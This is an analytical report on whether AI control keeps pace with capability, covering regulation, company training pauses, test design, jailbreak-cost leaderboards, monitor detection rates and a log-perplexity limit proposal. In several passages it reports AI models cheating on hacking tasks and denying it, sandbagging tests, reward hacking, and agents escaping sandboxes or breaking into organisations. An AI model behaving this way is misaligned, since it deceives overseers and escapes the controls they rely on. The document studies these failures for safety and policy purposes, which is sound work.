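| White House accord | 29 September 2026 | Nothing, because it is voluntary |
| EU AI Act's enforcement powers over general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Information, access for evaluation, corrective measures or withdrawal from the EU market, and fines |
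| California's SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | A published safety framework and reports of serious incidents, with civil penalties |
| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Published safety plans and rapid incident reports, with civil penalties |

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump. They promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Amodei says the accord also encourages steps similar to embedding outside evaluators. But no agency or court can enforce the accord, so its effect depends on whether the signatories fear public criticism.

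The European Commission has the strongest powers of the four. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and, if necessary, order its developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers apply mainly to models put on the European market, so it is less clear how far they cover a model that an American company runs only in its own laboratory, as OpenAI did before the July attack.

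The two state laws mostly require disclosure. California's law requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks and how far they used outside evaluators, but it does not require them to hire an independent auditor. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that a state can also sue after something goes wrong. None of the four measures requires a developer to get government approval before training a more capable model.

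Amodei is asking Congress for that kind of power. According to WPXI, he wants the law to block the training or deployment of models that cross certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety. He also wants federal law to set a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas, Lotz reports. Others in Washington want federal law to override state rules.

New laws would probably take longer than new safeguards. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained its powers over general-purpose models more than five years later. If time horizons double every seven months, they grow by a factor of more than 500 in that time. Lawmakers can reduce the harm from this delay by writing duties that do not depend on a particular technology, such as reporting incidents, and by leaving technical thresholds to a regulator that can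 change them quickly.

### Whether the pauses came in time

The pauses are evidence that companies can still stop their own work, an important part of control. OpenAI interrupted training that was central to its business without needing any competitor to agree first. Supporters of continued development can fairly say that the system corrected itself, because people found a problem, stopped the work and strengthened the safeguards before resuming.

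But most of the interruptions came after safeguards had failed. OpenAI's August pause followed an attack on another company, and its September pause began after a model had reached the internet. The company had also continued testing before the July attack despite several warnings, and the ability to stop is of limited use if people do not recognise when they should.

The GPT-6.1 Astra case is more reassuring because OpenAI's tests found the problem before customers received the model. However, those tests could not prevent harm during internal use, and the July attack showed that an unreleased model can do damage outside the company. Anthropic's November delay came at the earliest stage of development, before the risky model existed. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the delay is the year's best example of a developer holding back capability until its safeguards improved.

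Six weeks is short compared with the time safety work can take. Suppose again that a safeguard takes a year and horizons double every four months. If progress stopped for six weeks of that year, horizons would be about 6.3 times as long when the safeguard was ready, instead of 8 times. To limit growth to a factor of two, the developer would have to stop for eight months or finish the safeguard in four.

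Moving staff could help more than the delay itself. If extra engineers cut the year's work to nine months, horizons would be about 4.8 times their starting length when the safeguard was ready, even without a pause. Anthropic's transfers could also keep helping after pretraining resumes, if the staff stay in their new jobs and extra people can speed up the work.

Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. As of early December, nobody outside the company knows whether it will. It will make that decision while answerable to shareholders and only a few months ahead of its rivals.

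## What measurements would show the gap widening or closing

If Anthropic resumes pretraining in January, it will have judged that its safeguards are good enough for the next model. Outsiders could check that judgement only if people had agreed beforehand what to measure. Researchers can already measure parts of control, but rarely on the same models and tasks they use to measure capability.

### What a valid test needs

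A test that could show which way the gap is moving needs four things:

- one kind of harm, such as breaking into a company's network
- fixed tasks, tools and permissions, so that only the model and its safeguards change
- successive models, preferably from the same developer
- a measure of control alongside the measure of capability.

One of the clearest results of 2026 measured capability but not control. On 1 December AISI published its tests of OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over the target systems in every completed run. This is good evidence that hacking ability rose between models. But AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no people or AI systems were defending the network,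 so the test could not show whether safeguards or defenders would have stopped the attacks.

The network also had a faulty router setting that let the models reach protected services more easily than AISI intended. If AISI corrects this before it tests another model, it will have to retest the older ones too. The test can also measure little further progress. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) reports that AISI took five months to build the test and that a model solved it the first time AISI used it. Since a success rate can't exceed 100%, further gains will show only in time and cost. The median successful run has already fallen from 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra to 15.4 hours and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

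A tester could measure control as well by running each model with its safeguards off and then on. The table shows invented results for 100 attempted attacks.

| Invented example | Succeed with safeguards off | Of these, stopped by safeguards | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Newer model | 60 | 57 | 3 |

The safeguards improved from stopping 90% of the dangerous attacks to stopping 95%, but the gap widened because three attacks got through instead of two. In this narrow setting, both terms of the subtraction G(t) have the same unit, as Sienicki and Sienicki require. The design gives no total for AI as a whole, because nobody knows how to combine different kinds of failure, such as a stolen database and a failed shutdown, into one number.

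The tester also needs about 4,700 runs of each model to distinguish a 1% rate of misbehaviour from a 0.5% rate with conventional reliability. Even 3,000 runs without a violation show only that the true rate is probably below about one in 1,000.

### Candidate indicators

| Indicator | Sign of widening | Sign of closing | Main confounder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of unauthorized action per run | The rate rises, or stays level while each violation does more damage | The rate falls on tests that the developer did not design | Models may recognise the test |
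| Detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate | Monitors catch a smaller share of violations by each new model | Monitors catch a larger share, even when a model writes little reasoning | Developers may change the monitor and the model together |
| Time from a new capability to a tested safeguard | Safeguards arrive later and later relative to the models that need them | Safeguards are ready before the model runs | Late testing makes the response look fast |
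| Expert effort needed to defeat misuse safeguards | Effort falls, or rises too slowly to offset the growing danger of what the safeguards protect | Effort rises faster than that danger, including for the weakest widely available model | Attackers' skills and tools also improve |
| Attacks that succeed with safeguards on | More get through with each new model | Fewer get through, although more would succeed without safeguards | Test attackers may not resemble real ones |

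To measure unauthorized action, testers need records of what agents did, because they can't rely on the agents' own accounts. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI caught all five models it tested cheating on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. Testers also need to count attempted attacks separately from completed ones. Separate counts would have shown how much of the difference between Astra and Sol in AISI's supply-chain tests was due to skill.

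Outside comparisons of AI companies are becoming available. On 1 December the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which covers 17 benchmarks. Across its 25 reward-hacking scenarios, the rate of reward hacking ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. With differences this large, a chart of the most capable model over time could show a sudden improvement or decline just because another company took the lead. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also does private work for AI companies and developed 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia. The results don't obviously favor Nvidia, whose open models had some of the highest rates of reward hacking. One set of results cannot show a trend, so the tracker will be more useful when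 Gray Swan repeats the tests on later models.

Detection rates can be compared only at the same false-alarm rate. A monitor typically gives each run a suspicion score, and people choose the score that triggers an alarm. Suppose a developer reports that its monitor caught 90% of violations by both its old model and its new one. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the old model's honest runs but 5% of the new model's, the new model is harder to monitor. With false alarms held at 1%, the monitor would catch less than 90% of the new model's violations.

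AISI has seen something similar in its work on sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. Its monitors became less accurate when AISI moved to a larger model and a more complicated task, possibly because they misclassified genuine errors as sandbagging. A tester can separate changes in the model from changes in the monitor by running both the old and new monitors on both models. This comparison matters more as models change, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

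AISI took about nine weeks to respond to its own summer incident. Its security monitoring flagged the agent on 28 July. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, says that the promised safeguards were in place and most tests could resume. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra during those weeks. But the nine weeks are counted from a failure, and the models had acquired the relevant skills earlier. A better measure of response time would run from when a test first found a dangerous skill to when outsiders had tried and failed to defeat the new safeguard.

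The gap can also widen if defenders have less time to respond, even if they work as fast as before. AISI found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. If defenders need six months to prepare for a new hacking skill, in 2025 they would usually have finished before an open model acquired it, but now they might not.

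### Misuse safeguards that have become stronger

The best evidence that control is improving comes from safeguards against biological misuse. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government published in December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. AISI measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of malicious requests. Finding one took 10 minutes on the earlier system, using a weakness that was already public. On the later system it took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

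Companies had added safeguards in the meantime, including safety training and programs that check conversations as they happen. AISI found little sign that models become safer just by becoming more capable. In data from a public competition, capability explained about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack (R² = 0.097). Progress against biological misuse therefore gives little reason to expect progress in other areas unless companies fund safeguards there too.

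It is harder to say whether the gap in biology closed, because capability was rising too, and nobody has measured the effort required for misuse and the danger it poses on a common scale. In one AISI study, people without scientific training wrote experimental protocols for recovering a virus, and those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as those who used only the internet. The gap may have narrowed if seven hours of expert work deters nearly everyone who would misuse that help, but it may not have if determined groups can easily spend that time.

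Xander Davies, who works on these attacks at AISI, calls the effort measure a "pretty rough metric". A lucky idea can shorten an attack by hours, and two systems are too few to establish a trend. Davies also says in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) that his team's methods become more sophisticated whenever defences improve. If a stronger team needed seven hours on the later system, the safeguards may have improved more than the figures suggest, though real attackers can improve too.

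Progress has also been uneven. For one model, Davies's team needed about five hours to defeat the safeguards on biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. At least some hacking safeguards appear to be stronger than those 10-minute ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI later needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

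The nonprofit FAR.AI measures the effort needed to jailbreak a model in dollars. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), it ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models, combining more than 60 publicly documented techniques. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it put the cost above $14,200. The attacks were basic, so a skilled team might still succeed.

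An attacker whom one model refuses can try another. The public's protection therefore depends on

min(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

where each c is the cost of defeating one of the n models capable of giving the harmful help. On FAR.AI's figures the minimum is $58, however strong the other safeguards are. If Anthropic doubled the cost of defeating Claude, the gap for Anthropic's own model might close a little, but the gap for society would stay the same until the weakest safeguards improved. Open models set an even lower minimum, because users can cheaply remove their safeguards.

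The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, is drafting a rating system that grades a jailbreak partly by how much it adds to what attackers can already do with existing tools. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* points out that this baseline moves as models evolve. The average severity of new jailbreaks could therefore fall because attackers had better alternatives, even if safeguards were no better. A moving baseline suits engineers deciding what to repair first, but anyone studying a trend would have to rate old and new jailbreaks against the same baseline.

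### Log-perplexity and common limits on development

On the capability side, Jakub Pachocki has proposed a measure that would apply across the industry. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which OpenAI published on 22 November, he argues that developers should compare their models by log-perplexity. For a text of N tokens, this is

−(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and the sum covers all N tokens. Perplexity is e raised to this power. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity is ln 2, or about 0.69, and its perplexity is 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

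OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table gives Pachocki's values. The third column is a geometric mean derived from the second, assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with it |
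|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive use of written reasoning |
| A later internal model | about 0.76 | 47% | A surge of mathematical results |
| Future models | about 0.68 to 0.7 | 50% | Further transformative abilities, as yet unknown |

These small differences compound with each token. Over 100 tokens of code, the model at 0.76 assigns the correct text about three million times as much probability as GPT-4 does.

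Pachocki thinks that new abilities come mainly from pretraining and that later training draws them out. Benchmarks go out of date as models master them, but developers can keep measuring log-perplexity, which also tracks progress regardless of AI's share of the research.

He proposes that developers agree on how to evaluate models expected to reach the 0.68 to 0.7 range, and have people try to find holes in the safety cases for those models by the time anyone first uses them. Developers would also commit not to pass a common limit, based on log-perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. They would then agree on the next limit and what they had to achieve before passing it.

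Pachocki has not set the first limit or a date for it, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes. He also has not said what the milestone is, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to a Reuters report cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

### Objections to log-perplexity

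The most immediate objection concerns tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic would appear closer to a limit. Suppose one tokenizer splits 4,000 bytes of text into 1,000 tokens and another splits it into 1,250. A model that scores 0.80 per token with the first predicts the text as well as a model that scores 0.64 with the second, because 1,000 × 0.80 and 1,250 × 0.64 are both 800. Yet a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model.

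The solution is to divide the total by the length of the text instead of the number of tokens:

bits per byte = (N × log-perplexity) / (B × ln 2)

where B is the number of bytes. Both models score about 0.29. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests this measure for comparing companies. His company has already published a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, which it could compare directly with OpenAI's because it used the same tokenizer and, with permission, the same test data. So the problem with tokenizers is real but soluble.

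Gains after pretraining are a more serious problem for a limit based on log-perplexity alone. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Yet METR's time horizons rose about sixtyfold between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning produced much of that growth, and the limit would have allowed nearly all of it. Pachocki concedes that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases capability without lowering perplexity, which is one reason to add the "other measurements" he mentions but does not name.

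The floor is also unknown. Log-perplexity is the sum of a model's avoidable error and a floor that no model can get below, because some text is unpredictable. A model that improves from 0.76 to 0.69 has removed 44% of its avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 15% if the floor is 0.30. Pachocki acknowledges this and expects smaller improvements to bring larger gains in intelligence as models approach the floor, so equal steps in the limit would not be equal steps in capability.

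*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares log-perplexity to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence but not proportional to it. No one knew in advance which abilities would appear at which scores. A limit at 0.70 would be a precaution, because no one knows whether a particular danger begins there.

OpenAI's test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that measurement has distorted the shape of its curve. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 0.91 to 0.76 unless the set is tiny. With 100,000 independent tokens, for example, the margin of error would be only about 0.01 if the error on each token varied by about 1.5. Tokens in real code are not independent, so the true margin would be wider.

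The choice of text is a bigger concern than the amount. A model could get better at predicting OpenAI's code because it trained on similar programs, without improving as much at anything else. The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may also have distorted OpenAI's curve if the company did not correct for it. A larger and more varied set, held by a neutral body, would help with both problems.

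Even on suitable text, a lower log-perplexity does not guarantee more correct answers, as *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically. Suppose two models repeatedly choose the likelier of two tokens. One always gives the right token a probability of 60%, so it is always correct, and its log-perplexity is 0.51. The other gives the right token 99% nine times out of ten and 40% the tenth time. It is wrong once in ten, but its log-perplexity is only 0.10. This is a reason not to treat a small difference in log-perplexity as a difference in ability, but it does not explain a trend across many generations of models.

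A developer could also cheat. The AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Manheim, argues that a company could easily worsen a model's score while barely reducing the abilities it cares about, for instance by training the model to predict the test text badly. Manheim thinks log-perplexity would be harder to game than most alternatives, but agrees that limiting only pretraining is not enough. More fundamentally, Stein-Perlman objects that companies would keep discovering better training methods while they waited. If the agreement collapsed, or someone stole the methods, capability could jump all at once. He would rather limit computing power or delay the use of new models.

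These objections all concern how well the proposal measures capability, but log-perplexity does not measure control. Two companies could both have models with a log-perplexity of 0.76, while outside tests find that one company's monitors catch 95% of attempted sabotage and the other's catch 50%, at the same false-alarm rate. The monitoring milestone is the only part of the proposal that concerns control, and Pachocki has not yet specified it.

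Log-perplexity also measures general ability, so it could not be the capability half of a test for one kind of harm. It would work better as a trigger. When a model reached an agreed score, its developer would have to run harm-specific tests with safeguards off and on, and could not train a stronger model until outsiders had confirmed that few enough attacks got through. Such a rule would need an extra trigger for large gains after pretraining. It would also help if other companies published their scores. Mowshowitz thinks even scores that outsiders cannot compare between companies would be useful, because they would show how fast each company was improving.

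### What safety scorecards grade

Most scorecards comparing AI companies on safety assess what the companies promise and disclose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the published safety policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best features of all 12 policies would have scored 54%, so most could score much higher by adopting provisions from one another's policies.

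Among other things, Stelling and colleagues looked for commitments that if a measure of risk reaches a set level, a measure of control must reach a matching one. Pachocki proposes something similar for the whole industry. But every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and safeguards against loss of control were badly underdeveloped. The study is evidence that companies have not said what adequate control would be.

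A scorecard of companies' written commitments does not measure the gap, because a policy can change without any change in what a company does. For example, dropping its promise to pause would lower Anthropic's grade, yet the company later delayed pretraining anyway. Anthropic also had the leading score in 2025, but its models broke into three organisations the following year. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that written commitments may not reflect practice and that their grading involves judgement.

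The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, with 33 indicators in six areas that include company practices beyond these policies. That breadth helps readers compare companies, but a company could raise its overall grade by publishing more about its governance while its agents became harder to contain. The index is better evidence about which companies accept scrutiny than about whether their safeguards keep up with their models. FAR.AI and Gray Swan test performance directly, so repeating their tests could show a trend that policy grades cannot.

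### Results that should change minds

People can agree in advance on what a result would mean even if they expect different results. Suppose outside testers find that fewer attacks get through with each of three successive models, and both sides had agreed that this result had a 20% chance if the gap were widening and a 70% chance if it were not. Someone who had been 80% sure that the gap was widening should now be about 53% sure, while someone who had thought it 20% likely should now put it at about 7%. They would still disagree, but the first person would have good reason to reconsider how urgent a slowdown is.

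People who want development to slow should worry less if that happened on tests the developers had neither designed nor seen. They should worry even less if monitors kept catching sabotage by models that wrote down little or none of their reasoning. They should also worry less if AI sped up hard safety research, where no automatic score exists, as much as it sped up pretraining. Chen and colleagues have shown only that AI can help with faults people already know how to measure.

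Supporters of a halt could answer that success with today's models does not show that the same methods will control a superintelligence. A developer could provide some evidence on this question by publishing, before it trains a much stronger model, how often it expects the model to break rules and how many violations it expects its monitors to catch. Forecasts that held through several large jumps in capability would give supporters of a halt less reason to expect present methods to fail suddenly, while badly wrong forecasts would strengthen their case.

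Developers who think they can keep control should change their minds if more attacks get through with each new model despite growing investment in safety. They should also reconsider if detection rates fall and no replacement for chain-of-thought monitoring is ready, or if a model causes serious outside harm after its safety case passed every review, because they could not blame the harm on a missing process. By OpenAI's own argument, developers should then stop advancing until their safeguards improve.

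Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary security to provide much of the protection against dangerous AI behaviour, and expect such behaviour to become visible before it does serious harm. An escape from a sandbox that already had the precautions OpenAI lacked in July would weaken the first expectation. A major attack by agents that had successfully hidden their earlier violations would weaken the second. If organisations that adopted those precautions had almost no escapes while models became much better at hacking, people who attribute the summer's incidents mainly to how models are trained should give more weight to the security explanation.

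Naam's argument for wide access to AI depends on whether defenders gain more from it than attackers. Researchers could test this by recording, for each serious software flaw, when an open model could first exploit it and when most users had installed the patch. If installation usually came first, the cybersecurity case for restricting open models would be weaker. If open models could usually exploit flaws months before most users had patched them, Naam would have reason to reconsider how widely companies should release the most capable models.
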